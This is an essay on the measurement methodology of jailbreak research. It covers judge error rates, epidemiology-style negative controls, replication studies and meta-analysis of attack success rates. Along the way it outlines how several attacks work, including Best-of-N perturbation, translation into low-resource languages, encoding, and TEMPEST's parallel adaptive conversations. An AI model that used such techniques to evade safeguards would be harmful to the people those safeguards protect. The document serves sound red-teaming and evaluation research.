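The most detailed evidence on how judges perform under attack comes from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They took 100 requests from HarmBench and tried five attacks on four open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. One of the five attacks simply sent the unmodified request repeatedly. A first judge, a classifier from the StrongREJECT project, scored the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had marked as harmful. (One passage in the paper gives the total as 6,442, but the numbers of labels from the two groups of labellers add up to 6,642.)

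The labellers rated 1,437 of these responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% of the first judge's successes in this sample were false. The paper's text swaps the percentages and gives 78% as harmful instead of 22%.

Schwinn and colleagues next tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the responses. HarmBench's own classifier correctly judged as few as 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unmodified requests, but up to 58% of the responses from a larger Gemma model.

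These figures don't show that judges do little better than chance on jailbreak responses in general, because one judge had already marked every harmless response in the sample as harmful, and the plain refusals that judges easily recognise never reached the labellers. Suppose an attack produces 9,000 obvious refusals, which a judge always classifies correctly, and 1,000 contested responses, which it classifies correctly 55% of the time. Its overall accuracy would be 95.5%. Earlier validation studies could therefore report high agreement with people even if judges did as badly on contested responses as Schwinn and colleagues found. The contested responses still matter because they largely determine the success rate.

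Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when only patients who test positive on a first test get the definitive one, so nobody learns how many cases the first test missed. Similarly, the audit can estimate the first judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that are really harmful), but not the judge's TPR or the number of successes it missed.

The gap also affects the paper's corrected success rates, which Schwinn and colleagues obtained by multiplying each reported rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a request, from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction removes false successes but doesn't restore missed ones. Precision × ASR equals TPR × α, so the result is too low whenever the judge misses a successful attack. For systems A and B above,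 it gives 0.38 and 0.45, when the true rate is 0.50 for both.

Schwinn and colleagues left out the unflagged responses because nearly all of them are refusals, and labelling them would have used up the budget. Labelling a random sample would still have helped to estimate how many harmful responses the judge missed. If a sample of 300 contained no harmful responses, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the harmful share at 1%. But Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 attempts at one request, so even 1% of the unflagged responses might outnumber the flagged ones.

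They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If precision is 22% and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five flagged responses is harmful is 1 − 0.78⁵, or 71%. Independence is doubtful, though, because a model may never give a harmful answer to a particular request, in which case every flagged response is a false alarm, however many are collected.

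Adding judges does not solve the problem either. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Schwinn and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy fell as low as 17% on the responses that every other judge had got wrong. A rule that four of five judges must agree, like the one in the red-team study of Fable 5, gives much less protection if the judges make the same mistakes.

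Some attacks may even select for such mistakes. One of the five attacks in the audit changes its prompt based on a judge's verdicts, so it can raise its score either by getting more harmful responses or by getting harmless ones that the judge wrongly flags. Epidemiologists can usually treat a blood test's error rates as fixed, because a virus doesn't adapt to produce false positives.

Some of the disagreement between judges and people may also come from different definitions of a harmful response. The labellers rated whether the model tried to comply, so they counted a response as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work. A judge that scores responses by their usefulness to an attacker could label the same response harmless, and that label would be correct under its definition.

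### Asking the same judge ten times

A judge's errors can be random or systematic. Monteuuis and colleagues at Qualcomm studied random errors by testing four attacks on five open-weight models, with two versions of Meta's Llama Guard as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row cut success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rate for one attack, PAIR, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks did not change.

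The cause was the judge's randomness. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, it repeated its first verdict every time, so the success rates stayed the same however often they asked. Under the ten-verdict rule, another attack's success rate was 86% at a temperature of zero and 32% at 1.0. Papers that leave out the judge's temperature are therefore hard to compare.

Monteuuis and colleagues treat the single-verdict rates as inflated, but had no human labels to check this. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row removes real successes as well as false ones. If a judge correctly labels a harmful response 95% of the time, the chance of it doing so ten times in a row is only 60% (0.95¹⁰). A majority vote over the ten verdicts would reduce random error while removing fewer real successes. Neither rule helps with systematic errors. For example, a judge at temperature zero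 that wrongly labels a translation as a harmful answer will do so all ten times.

The test set was also tiny. The main text describes ten goal prompts, so one changed verdict moves the success rate in a single run by ten points, but an appendix computes the confidence intervals as if there were 1,000 prompts. With ten prompts and five runs of each, a success rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%, and even that is too narrow because the five runs reuse the same prompts. There is good evidence that a judge's randomness can change a success rate, but much weaker evidence that it leaves rankings unchanged.

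### Negative controls in epidemiology

Correcting for a judge's errors addresses one known source of error. Epidemiologists can also look for error without knowing its source by running negative controls, which are tests where there is no true effect, so any effect that appears must be error. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen recommended these controls in 2010 for detecting confounding. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a handbook chapter from a network of health-data researchers, adds that they can reveal selection bias and measurement error.

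Studies of air pollution can use future pollution as a control. A slide from the Sentinel Initiative's *Negative Control Proximal Causal Learning* points out that tomorrow's pollution can't cause yesterday's illness. If a study like the one in Boston found that heart attacks were more common just before polluted days, something else, such as the season, would have to explain it. Another kind of control is an outcome that the treatment can't affect. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* describes studies that used injuries as a control for the flu vaccine and ingrown nails as a control for two blood-thinning drugs.

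A single control can reveal a bias, but a large set can show how big the bias usually is. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, reproduced three published drug-safety analyses, using databases similar to the original ones. One linked the tuberculosis drug isoniazid to liver injury, and the other two linked the antidepressant sertraline to stomach and gut bleeding. All three results were highly significant. They then ran the same analyses on control drugs, which, according to product labels and the medical literature, don't cause these conditions. About 5% of the controls should have been significant by chance, but 17 of 34 were significant in the isoniazid analysis and 33 of 46 in each of the sertraline analyses.

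Schuemie and colleagues used these false effects to calibrate the p-values. They assumed that the bias in each analysis varies from drug to drug and follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, which they estimated from the controls. For a new drug with an estimated effect y (the logarithm of the odds ratio) and standard error σ, the calibrated test statistic is:

z = (y − μ) ÷ √(τ² + σ²)

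The usual test sets μ and τ to zero, which assumes no bias. In one sertraline analysis, μ was 0.90, so a drug with no effect had a typical odds ratio of about 2.5, compared with 2.2 for sertraline. Accounting for bias raised sertraline's p-value from below 0.001 to 0.71, while isoniazid remained significant at 0.01. A larger study would not have made the sertraline result significant, because more patients shrink σ but leave τ unchanged.

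Calibration depends on choosing controls that suffer from the same biases as the real comparison. Schuemie and colleagues give the last digit of a person's postcode as a bad control for a study of diet. The digit doesn't cause disease, but it also isn't related to income or exercise, so it would make almost any study look unbiased. *Negative controls*, a review of the method's caveats, warns that two biases can also cancel out in a control, which hides both. The guidance paper *Negative controls and how to use them* tells researchers to define the source and expected direction of the bias in advance, so that the results are harder to explain away.

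### Controls for a jailbreak study

Red teams can write their own controls, such as a request that has no harmful answer, whereas Schuemie and colleagues had to search labels and literature for drugs that probably had no effect. Four controls would cover most of the errors described so far. The last is a positive control, in which the true answer is yes.

| Control | Known answer | What it detects | What it misses |
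|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests, with the same attack and judge | No response is harmful | False successes that the attack's style or garbled output causes | Useless answers to harmful requests, and successes the judge overlooks |
| Harmful requests with a meaningless rewrite in place of the attack | The attack's special design contributes nothing | Success that any disturbance of the prompt would have produced | Judge errors that occur equally with the real attack and the rewrite |
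| Unmodified harmful requests, with equal attempts | The attack contributes nothing | Success due to repeated sampling or to requests that break no policy | Judge errors that only the attack's responses cause |
| Confirmed harmful responses, mixed in with the others | Every one is a success | Successes the judge overlooks | False successes |

The harmless requests need to be similar to the harmful ones. A request for a bread recipe is a weak test, because few judges would mark the answer as harmful. A question about the history of a chemical weapons treaty is a better test, because the answer will contain alarming words but no dangerous instructions. If the judge is told to check only whether the model complied, it will flag every helpful answer to a harmless request, which shows that it is measuring compliance instead of harm.

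This control also measures the judge's false positive rate for whole goals directly, so the team doesn't need to know how clustered the errors are. If an attack makes 100 attempts at each of 200 harmless requests and the judge records at least one success on 24 of the requests, that rate is 12%. The team can use the 12% in the correction, provided that the judge errs about as often on harmless responses to harmful requests.

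Meaningless rewrites work like a placebo. If an attack adds an optimised string of characters to each request, the control adds a random string of the same length. But random changes can also get past a model's refusals, which is how Best-of-N works, so some of the control's successes may be real. A high success rate on the control therefore shows that the attack's success can't all be credited to the optimisation, but it doesn't prove that the judge made errors.

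The unmodified prompts, which serve as the repeated-sampling baseline, have a different weakness. They tend to produce ordinary refusals and answers, while an attack may produce translations, fiction or broken text that confuses the judge. An attack could score higher than this baseline only because the judge misjudges its outputs more often. The harmless requests would probably reveal this problem, which is a reason to run both controls.

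For the positive control, a team could take responses from a model without safeguards and have people confirm that they are harmful. The team should then rewrite them in the form the attack produces, such as the same language or fictional setting, because a judge that flags harmful instructions when they are stated plainly may miss them in a story. The share that the judge flags estimates the TPR, which is missing from the audit by Schwinn and colleagues.

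With enough meaningless rewrites, a team could also copy the calibration. Suppose 30 of them beat the unmodified prompts by an average of 6 percentage points, and the true size of this advantage varies between rewrites with a standard deviation of 5. A new attack beats the unmodified prompts by 15 points, with a standard error of 5. The usual test gives z = 15 ÷ 5 = 3, or a p-value of 0.003. The calibrated test gives:

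z = (15 − 6) ÷ √(5² + 5²) ≈ 1.27

The p-value is now 0.20, so the attack's advantage is within the range that meaningless rewrites produce. These numbers are invented. A real calibration would hold only for one target, judge and set of goals. Schuemie and colleagues say that researchers must repeat their calibration for every database, and a red team would have to repeat its calibration whenever the developer updates the model.

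## Whether published jailbreak results replicate

Researchers usually check a published result by running the test again. But they use "replication" for several kinds of rerun, and a jailbreak result can pass one and fail another.

| What the second team changes | What it learns | What a much lower success rate could mean |
|---|---|---|
| As little as possible (direct replication) | Whether the result recurs | The first team was lucky or selective, or the second team built the attack badly |
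| The judge or the goal prompts | Whether the result depends on how the first team measured success | The first judge was too lenient or the prompts too easy, or the new ones are stricter than the claim requires |
| The target | Whether the attack carries over to other models | The attack is narrow, or newer models resist it, and the original result may still be correct |

### Thirty rebuilt attacks

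*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on direct replication. It used language models to rebuild 30 published attacks. One model read the paper describing an attack and wrote a detailed plan, a second wrote the code, and a third checked the code against the plan. For 22 of the attacks, the models could also consult code that the inventors had released. Building an attack took 28 minutes on average.

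For each attack, Fang and colleagues picked one result from the paper's main table, usually for the most recent GPT model. They ran the rebuilt attack on the same target and prompt collection, with the same judge where they could. The published success rates averaged 84%, and the rebuilt attacks averaged 0.26 percentage points higher. The differences ranged from −16 to +20 points, with a mean absolute difference of 5.7 points. (Three of the differences in their table don't match the rates beside them. Recalculating from the rates gives a mean absolute difference of 5.9 points and the same overall mean.) Eighteen of the 30 rebuilt attacks came within five points of the published rate.

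This is close agreement. If two teams each tested an attack with a true success rate of 85% on 100 separate goals, their results would differ by about four points on average by chance alone.

The 15 attacks with published rates of at least 90% scored an average of 3.2 points lower in the rerun, while the other 15 scored 3.7 points higher, so the changes nearly cancel in the overall mean. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because a rate near 100% has little room to rise. One would also expect this pattern if luck had helped produce the highest published rates.

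### The repair rule

If a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, Fang and colleagues had a second coding agent look for the cause, patch the code and run the attack again. They kept the patched version only if it succeeded at least as often as the unpatched one. Attacks that exceeded the published rate by more than 10 points were not checked this way. Because the rule keeps the better of two noisy results, it can only raise the average, and some of the increase may be luck.

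The effect on the average is small because only six of the 30 attacks went through repair. Fang and colleagues report that the mean shortfall of those six fell from 16.2 points to 7.6, which adds 1.7 points to the mean of all 30. The final rates in their table imply a slightly larger effect, of 2.1 points. Without the repairs, the mean difference would have been about −1.5 or −1.8 points instead of +0.26.

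Four attacks overshot their published rates by more than 10 points. If a check on these had lowered their rates by as much as the repairs raised the others, the mean difference would have been about −0.9. The largest overshoot was 20 points, for SATA-MLM. Fang and colleagues attribute it partly to stronger retries in their version, so they had probably built a better attack than the one in the paper. The one-sided rule helps explain why the mean difference was so close to zero, but not why most of the individual results were close to the published ones.

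The choice of papers may matter more. Fang and colleagues considered only papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100 harmful requests. They also left out attacks that need access to a model's internals, such as GCG. Their 30 attacks come from 26 papers, whereas the repositories they cite list more than 200 attacks. Most of the 26 papers came with usable code, and researchers who release their code may do more careful work. The typical jailbreak paper is probably harder to reproduce.

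Fang and colleagues built five of the attacks twice, once with the inventors' code and once from the paper alone. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the papers. For one attack, GTA, leaving out the code lowered the rate by 48.6 points, so a team that had only the paper might have wrongly reported that the attack didn't replicate. Even with the code, using a different model to write the plan lowered GTA's rate from 100% to 46%. A low rate in a rerun is therefore weak evidence against the original paper until somebody has ruled out mistakes in rebuilding the attack.

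A rerun can also closely agree with the original paper when both success rates are wrong. The reruns mostly used the same kind of judge as the original papers, so they would have repeated many of its mistakes. If a judge counts useless answers as successes the first time, it will probably do so again, and the two rates will match.

### The Scots Gaelic attack

The best-known failure to replicate a jailbreak concerns *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, October 2023). Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate to put the 520 AdvBench requests into languages for which models have seen little text. They sent the translations to gpt-4-0613, a fixed version of GPT-4, and translated the answers back into English. People then labelled the answers. In Scots Gaelic, 43% of the requests got past the safeguards, 45% were refused and 12% got unclear answers. In English,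 fewer than 1% succeeded.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) describes an attempt to reproduce the 43%, in which GPT-4's answers were generally vacuous or incoherent. In one example, detailed in *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*, Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-4 a request for bomb-making instructions that Yong and colleagues had used to illustrate the attack. The answer began much like the part that Yong and colleagues had published, but the rest was too vague to help anyone build a bomb.

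GPT-4 seems to have behaved in much the same way both times, although people often cite this as a failed replication. The two teams defined success differently. Yong and colleagues' labellers counted an answer as a success if it engaged with the request and stayed on topic, which the vague answer arguably does. The second team looked for answers that would help an attacker. They described the quality of the answers but didn't report how many of the 520 requests succeeded, so there is no second rate to compare with the 43%.

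The rerun does undermine a stronger claim in the original paper's abstract, where Yong and colleagues say that GPT-4 gave users "actionable items" towards their harmful goals 79% of the time when an attacker could choose among several languages. They labelled responses by whether GPT-4 engaged with the request, which doesn't establish that its answers were actionable.

Yong and colleagues' labellers classed as unclear any answer that only translated the request back into English, so the 43% doesn't come from the weakness Nguyen and colleagues found in keyword matching.

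*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that simply translating a harmful request no longer gets past newer models' safeguards effectively, although conversations over several turns still can. In those conversations, human translators raised the success rates for isiXhosa and isiZulu by 28.6% and 30.6% compared with automated testing. A low success rate with machine translation may therefore be due more to poor translation than to effective safeguards.

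### A stricter judge and new prompts

The StrongREJECT team also tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, using a new set of 313 requests. Their judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 on how specific and convincing it is, and gives refusals a zero. Most jailbreaks scored far below the success rates in the papers that introduced them. Bowen and colleagues say many with published rates near 100% scored below 0.2.

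This doesn't necessarily contradict *Jailbreak Foundry*, because the two projects tested different things. Fang and colleagues tried to keep everything the same and mostly got the published rates. The StrongREJECT team changed the requests, the judge and often the target, so their experiment can't show which change lowered the results. They also reported average scores, not success rates. If every answer scores 0.4, the average is 0.4, but the success rate is 0% with a threshold of 0.5 and 100% with one of 0.3.

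Still, the judge probably accounted for a large part of the difference. StrongREJECT tested the same 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained by its developers to comply with harmful requests. Dolphin would answer anyway, so any drop in its scores had to come from worse answers. The jailbreaks that most often prevented refusals in other models tended to lower Dolphin's scores the most. The pattern was similar with harmless exam questions. GPT-4o normally answered 75% of them correctly, but fewer than 15% when they were written in an encoding called Base64. A judge that checks only for refusals will miss this loss of quality.

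### Prompting techniques that failed to replicate

Attempts to replicate research on other language model behaviour have had worse results. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) tested five published claims about how wording affects a model's reasoning, using six models and 750 hand-checked questions. None of the claims concerned jailbreaks, but as in jailbreak experiments, researchers changed a prompt and measured how often the model gave a certain kind of answer.

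One well-known technique is to tell the model to think step by step. The original researchers reported an average improvement of about 36% across 17 models. Vaugrante and colleagues used the same wording and found an average improvement of 0%. Four of the five techniques made no significant difference overall, and the fifth, which repeats the question, helped only the two Llama 3 models.

Vaugrante and colleagues used different questions and mostly newer models, so these were not direct replications. Some newer models already reason step by step without being asked, so the instruction to do so may have become redundant even if the original result was correct. Their tests could also miss small effects. The inventors of the repetition technique had reported a gain of about 2.7 points on GPT models. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right, a comparison with 750 questions per condition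 would detect a real gain of that size only about a quarter of the time.

Vaugrante and colleagues made their most damaging finding from the original EmotionPrompting results, without rerunning the experiment. EmotionPrompting adds phrases to a prompt, such as a reminder that the task matters to the user's career, and its inventors had advertised a relative improvement of 115%. That figure depended on picking the best of 11 phrases. Averaged over all the phrases, the improvement on the same group of tasks was 4.42%. This is the kind of selective reporting that critics of epidemiology look for.

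### TEMPEST on ten newer models

TEMPEST is an attack in which one model holds several conversations with the target at once, drops the unpromising ones and adapts the rest. Its inventors reported success rates of 97% to 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), Richard Young (not the statistician S. Stanley Young) tested it on ten newer models with the 100 JailbreakBench requests. The attack's success rate was between 96% and 100% on six models, and 42%, 55%, 73% and 78% on the other four.

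Despite its title, this study tests whether TEMPEST carries over to new targets, and it included none of the three original ones. It also used DeepSeek V3.1 instead of GPT-4 to write the attack prompts, and allowed six parallel conversations instead of five. The low rates therefore don't show that the original figures were wrong.

Richard Young concludes that the results support the hypothesis that TEMPEST still works. But by the study's own standard, a rate within five points of the original counts as persistence, and one more than 10 points lower suggests a meaningful improvement in safety. Six models meet the first condition and four the second, so the result is mixed. The lowest rate, 42%, came from a version of Kimi K2 that reasons at length before answering, while the standard version had a rate of 97%. A later team that wrote only "Kimi K2" in its methods section could report either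 figure, depending on which version it tested.

DeepSeek V3.1 also served as the main judge. In a sample of 500 conversations, it agreed with a second judge, Llama Guard 3, 79% of the time. DeepSeek labelled 74 conversations harmful that Llama Guard did not, and Llama Guard labelled 32 harmful that DeepSeek did not. Nobody labelled a sample by hand, so the true success rates could be somewhat lower.

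### Replication in epidemiology

Epidemiology's critics most often cite a count by S. Stanley Young and Alan Karr, in which randomised trials confirmed none of 52 observational claims. For five of the claims, the trials found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Many of the claims were about vitamins and diet, where people who choose the healthier option tend to differ from others in many ways.

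Later work on medicines has found much closer agreement. In 2023 the RCT-DUPLICATE project, led by researchers at Harvard, published its attempts to imitate 32 randomised drug trials using insurance records. The observational analysis and the trial reached the same conclusion about statistical significance in 24 cases. When the researchers could closely copy the trial's design, the two agreed in 15 of 16 cases, compared with nine of 16 when they couldn't. Neither project sampled observational studies at random, so neither gives a replication rate for epidemiology as a whole.

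These comparisons with trials are more demanding than anything in *Jailbreak Foundry*. A randomised trial removes most of the confounding that might have produced the observational result, whereas the rebuilt attacks kept the original method of measurement. A project called REPEAT is closer to *Jailbreak Foundry*, because it reproduced 150 observational studies from their published methods and the same databases. It reported in 2022 that the original and reproduced effects had a correlation of 0.85. The ratio between them was typically 1.0, but ranged from 0.3 to 2.1.

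In both fields, then, researchers who follow the published method usually get a similar number, but that number can still be wrong. When Schuemie and colleagues reproduced the study linking sertraline to bleeding, they again found a highly significant association, but their control drugs indicated that bias could account for it. In jailbreak research, the nearest equivalent to a randomised trial is to have people check the answers, with controls whose correct verdict is known.

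### Cheap reruns and retired models

Another study of heart attacks in Boston would need hundreds of new patients and probably several years, but the StrongREJECT team could run and score a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 requests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. Even the TEMPEST study, with more than 97,000 queries, took only 14 days and cost about $2,400. Human judgement is the expensive part, and the StrongREJECT team spent its whole labelling budget of $2,500 on 1,361 answers, each rated by five people.

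Jailbreak tests cost little to repeat, so it is reasonable to expect a direct replication before anyone relies on a result. The low cost also weakens the case for p-value plots, which people use to guess indirectly which studies would fail if repeated, because a critic of a jailbreak paper can often just repeat the test.

Researchers can repeat a jailbreak test only while the target model is available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0613, the target of the Scots Gaelic attack. OpenAI had already shut down an older version of GPT-4 in March, and it has scheduled the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for shutdown on January 14, 2027. Of the 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry*, nine targeted GPT-4 and 20 targeted GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. By mid-January, outside researchers will not be able to repeat 29 of the 30 tests through OpenAI's standard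 service.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. "chat-latest" refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI updated it on June 24, 2026, according to the company's *Changelog*, and again on October 7. A paper that gives only this name doesn't identify its target, and two teams that used it in May and November would have tested different models. Even a dated version may be used with separate filters that the developer can change. Richard Young mentions this problem with the TEMPEST results. The study reached most of its targets through cloud services, so its results don't separate the models from any filters around them.

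Anyone who keeps a copy of a model's downloadable weights can rerun the test years later, which largely avoids the problem. For other models, researchers can save the answers. If Yong and colleagues still have GPT-4's 520 answers to the Scots Gaelic requests, a new judge could score them today, although nobody can generate new ones. Safety concerns make such archives hard to share. Richard Young offers approved researchers copies of the TEMPEST conversations with the harmful passages replaced by category labels, but a second judge would need those passages to decide whether each attack had worked.

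## Pooling success rates from different studies

A jailbreak study is an experiment, because the researchers decide which attack to apply to each goal prompt. They can run every attack on the same prompts and the same target, whereas a medical trial can usually give each patient only one treatment. If an attack then gets more harmful answers than the unmodified prompts, with the same judge and the same number of attempts, hidden differences between the prompts can't explain the result. Epidemiologists' tools against confounding are therefore little needed within a single study.

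A comparison between models is still observational, because nobody assigns safety training to models at random. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna had the highest overall success rate under all three judges, but they say their results can't show why, because the models differ in design, training and settings.

### Confounding between papers

Confounding returns when a reviewer combines results from several papers, because each team picks its own target, judge and prompt collection. The 30 published results that Fang and colleagues reran come from 14 combinations of the three, and no combination covers more than seven attacks.

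Some of these choices also changed over time. Seven of the 15 earliest published attacks targeted GPT-4, while most of the 15 latest targeted GPT-4o and only two targeted GPT-4. A reviewer who used these results to test whether newer attacks work better than older ones would partly be comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.

In a conference presentation of the same project, Fang and colleagues give the example of two attacks with published success rates of 82.2% and 88.0%. The first figure comes from AdvBench prompts and GPT-4, the second from JailbreakBench prompts and GPT-4o. The difference of about six points could be due to the attacks, the prompts or the models.

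Other differences are harder to spot. Hong and colleagues tested an attack called ABJAttack, which uses an assistant model to help write its prompts. Changing only the assistant moved the success rate on one target from 27% to 61%. They then had HarmBench's classifier judge the saved responses twice. Depending on the assistant, it marked 83% to 94% of them as harmful when each was paired with the full attack prompt, but only 3% to 18% when each was paired with the original harmful request. Two papers could therefore name the same attack, target, prompts and judge and still report rates more than 70 points apart, depending on which text the judge was given with each response.

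### Risk-of-bias checklists and meta-regression

Medical reviewers often assess non-randomised studies of treatments with ROBINS-I, a checklist with seven domains. Most of them have a fairly natural equivalent in a jailbreak study:

| ROBINS-I domain | What an assessor could check in a jailbreak study |
|---|---|
| Confounding | Whether every attack ran on the same prompts and target |
| Selection of participants | Whether the team dropped goal prompts after seeing results |
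| Classification of interventions | Whether the code really carries out the attack that the paper names |
| Deviations from intended interventions | Whether some attacks got more attempts, or the target changed during the test |
| Missing data | How the team counted errors, empty responses and unreadable verdicts |
| Measurement of outcomes | How often the judge is wrong on each target and attack |
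| Selection of the reported result | Whether the team published every judge, prompt collection and setting that it tried |

Assessors of an air pollution study would spend much of their effort on the first domain, but a competent jailbreak study passes it almost automatically, so the last two domains matter most. The checklist would need new instructions for assessors, but it would probably work reasonably well on individual studies.

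Assessors can't detect confounding between studies with a tool they complete for one study at a time. All 30 papers in a review could get a perfect rating, and a comparison of their attacks would still be confounded if the attacks with the highest success rates were also tested on the weakest targets.

The usual remedy is meta-regression, which treats each study as one data point and estimates how much of the variation its characteristics explain. For success rates, a simple version would be:

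ln(rate ÷ (1 − rate)) = constant + target + judge + prompt collection + error

The left-hand side is the log odds, which statisticians prefer to the raw rate because it has no upper or lower limit. The 30 results involve four targets, seven kinds of judge and two prompt collections, so the equation has ten coefficients besides the constant. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten studies per coefficient, or about 100 here. Even 100 might not be enough if they were spread this unevenly. Only one of the 30 attacks targeted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the equation can't separate the strength of that attack from the weakness of the model.

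The equation also assumes that changing the target shifts the log odds of every attack by the same amount, but Fang and colleagues found that the average success rate fell for one group of attacks and rose for another. Attacks that revise their prompts in response to the target's answers averaged 71.5% on GPT-4 and 26.8% on GPT-5.1, while attacks that try many independent variants averaged 45.0% on GPT-4 and 50.9% on GPT-5.1. A single adjustment for the target therefore can't be right for both groups.

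Comparisons between types of attack can also depend on a single attack. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, attacks that disguise or encode the request had a success rate 2.3 percentage points higher than other attacks on one set of models. When one attack, CodeChameleon, was excluded, their success rate was 1.7 points lower than that of other attacks.

### Funnel plots

*Using selection models to assess sensitivity to publication bias*, a tutorial for reviewers, reports that nearly all medical meta-analyses that assess publication bias use funnel plots and related methods. Critics suspect publication bias when the less precise studies in a funnel plot have larger estimates.

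Success rates distort the plot because a rate's standard error depends on the rate itself:

standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n)

With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points at a success rate of 50% but 2.2 points at 95%. The second study looks more than twice as precise, although both teams used the same number of prompts. If studies of equal size report rates between 50% and 95%, the higher rates will appear more precise and the funnel plot will be lopsided even without selective reporting. Between 5% and 50%, the higher rates will appear less precise, which is the pattern that critics read as publication bias.

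Switching to log odds doesn't help. *The Incidence of Contrast-Induced Nephropathy and the Need of Dialysis*, a meta-analysis of kidney injury after medical imaging, notes that funnel plots can be inaccurate for extreme proportions and gives the standard error of the log odds, for r events among n patients, as √(1/r + 1/(n − r)). For three studies with 100 prompts each, the two scales give:

| Successes | Standard error of the rate | Log odds | Standard error of the log odds |
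|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 0.040 | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| 95 | 0.022 | 2.94 | 0.46 |

The study with 95 successes is the most precise on one scale and the least precise on the other. Depending on which scale they chose, a critic could therefore find signs of publication bias in these three studies or the opposite pattern. An attack that succeeds on all 100 prompts has infinite log odds, so the reviewer would have to adjust the data before plotting it.

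A better option is to plot the log odds against the number of prompts, because that number doesn't depend on the success rate. *Magnitude of standard precautions practices among healthcare workers in health facilities*, a meta-analysis of hygiene practices, attributes this proposal to Hunter and colleagues. But the method needs studies of many sizes, and jailbreak researchers tend to reuse the same collections of prompts. If most studies have 50, 100 or 520 prompts, the points form a few rows instead of a funnel. The number of prompts also isn't a good measure of a team's effort, because a study with 50 prompts may involve thousands of attempts.

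*Conducting proportional meta-analysis in different types of systematic reviews*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises against using funnel plots and the related Egger's and Begg's tests on proportions, because nobody has defined what a positive result would be. In jailbreak research, a high rate is a positive result for an attack paper but a negative one for a defence paper, so the direction of any bias depends on which papers the reviewer collects.

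Reviewers use funnel plots despite this disagreement. The hygiene meta-analysis describes it and then uses a funnel plot and Egger's test. Many of its points fell outside the funnel, and the reviewers concluded that studies with low rates were missing. But points also fall outside the funnel when the true rates differ, as they surely do between hospitals in different countries. Judging the plot by eye is unreliable even for ordinary medical comparisons. *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots* (Simmonds, 2015) found in simulations that measures designed to imitate visual inspection gave many false alarms and missed much real bias unless the number of studies was very large.

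A reviewer can still look for the missing results directly. *Ten simple rules for interpreting and evaluating a meta-analysis* recommends checking whether the search went beyond published journal articles to look for unpublished and negative studies. In red teaming, this would mean asking companies and red teams for tests they ran but never released.

### P-values

A p-value plot or p-curve needs a p-value from each study, but most jailbreak papers report no statistical tests. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that screen incoming prompts, is an exception. It compares success rates with chi-squared tests and names the test behind each statistical claim. The tests treat prompts as independent and unpaired, and the 30 results in its main table are not adjusted for multiple comparisons.

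A reviewer could calculate p-values from the counts in other papers, but would first need a null hypothesis. The obvious one, that the attack never works, is useless because a single true success refutes it as completely as 99 would. A more sensible one allows for the judge's mistakes by assuming that the reported rate equals the judge's false positive rate, but testing it requires a good estimate of that false positive rate.

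The other natural hypothesis is that the attack does no better than the unmodified prompts or a rival attack. The p-values will often be tiny, because many attacks have large effects. If Huang and colleagues had used 100 prompts for each attack in their uneven comparison with GCG, the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 would be more than eight standard errors, and the p-value would be far below one in a billion. In a p-curve analysis, this would count as strong evidence, even though unequal effort could still explain the gap.

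### What a pooled average describes

Heterogeneity statistics are more useful, because they show whether an average makes sense in the first place. In the standard random-effects model, the log odds in study i are:

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here μ is the average across all possible studies, uᵢ is how far the true value in study i lies from that average, and eᵢ is sampling error with variance sᵢ². The variance of the uᵢ is the between-study variance, τ². To estimate it, a reviewer first measures how far the k studies scatter around their weighted mean ȳ:

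Q = Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ÷ sᵢ²

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ Q

If the true values are all the same, Q should be about k − 1 and I² close to zero (reviewers set negative values to zero). A prediction interval then gives the range in which the true value for a new study should fall:

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the estimated average, and t comes from the t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. A confidence interval leaves out τ² because it describes uncertainty about the average, not how much the studies vary.

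Suppose six teams try one attack on six different systems, with 100 prompts each, and record 5, 10, 20, 80, 90 and 95 successes. The average log odds are 0, which corresponds to a success rate of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 85%. I² is 98%, τ is about 2.2, and the prediction interval runs from 0.1% to 99.9%.

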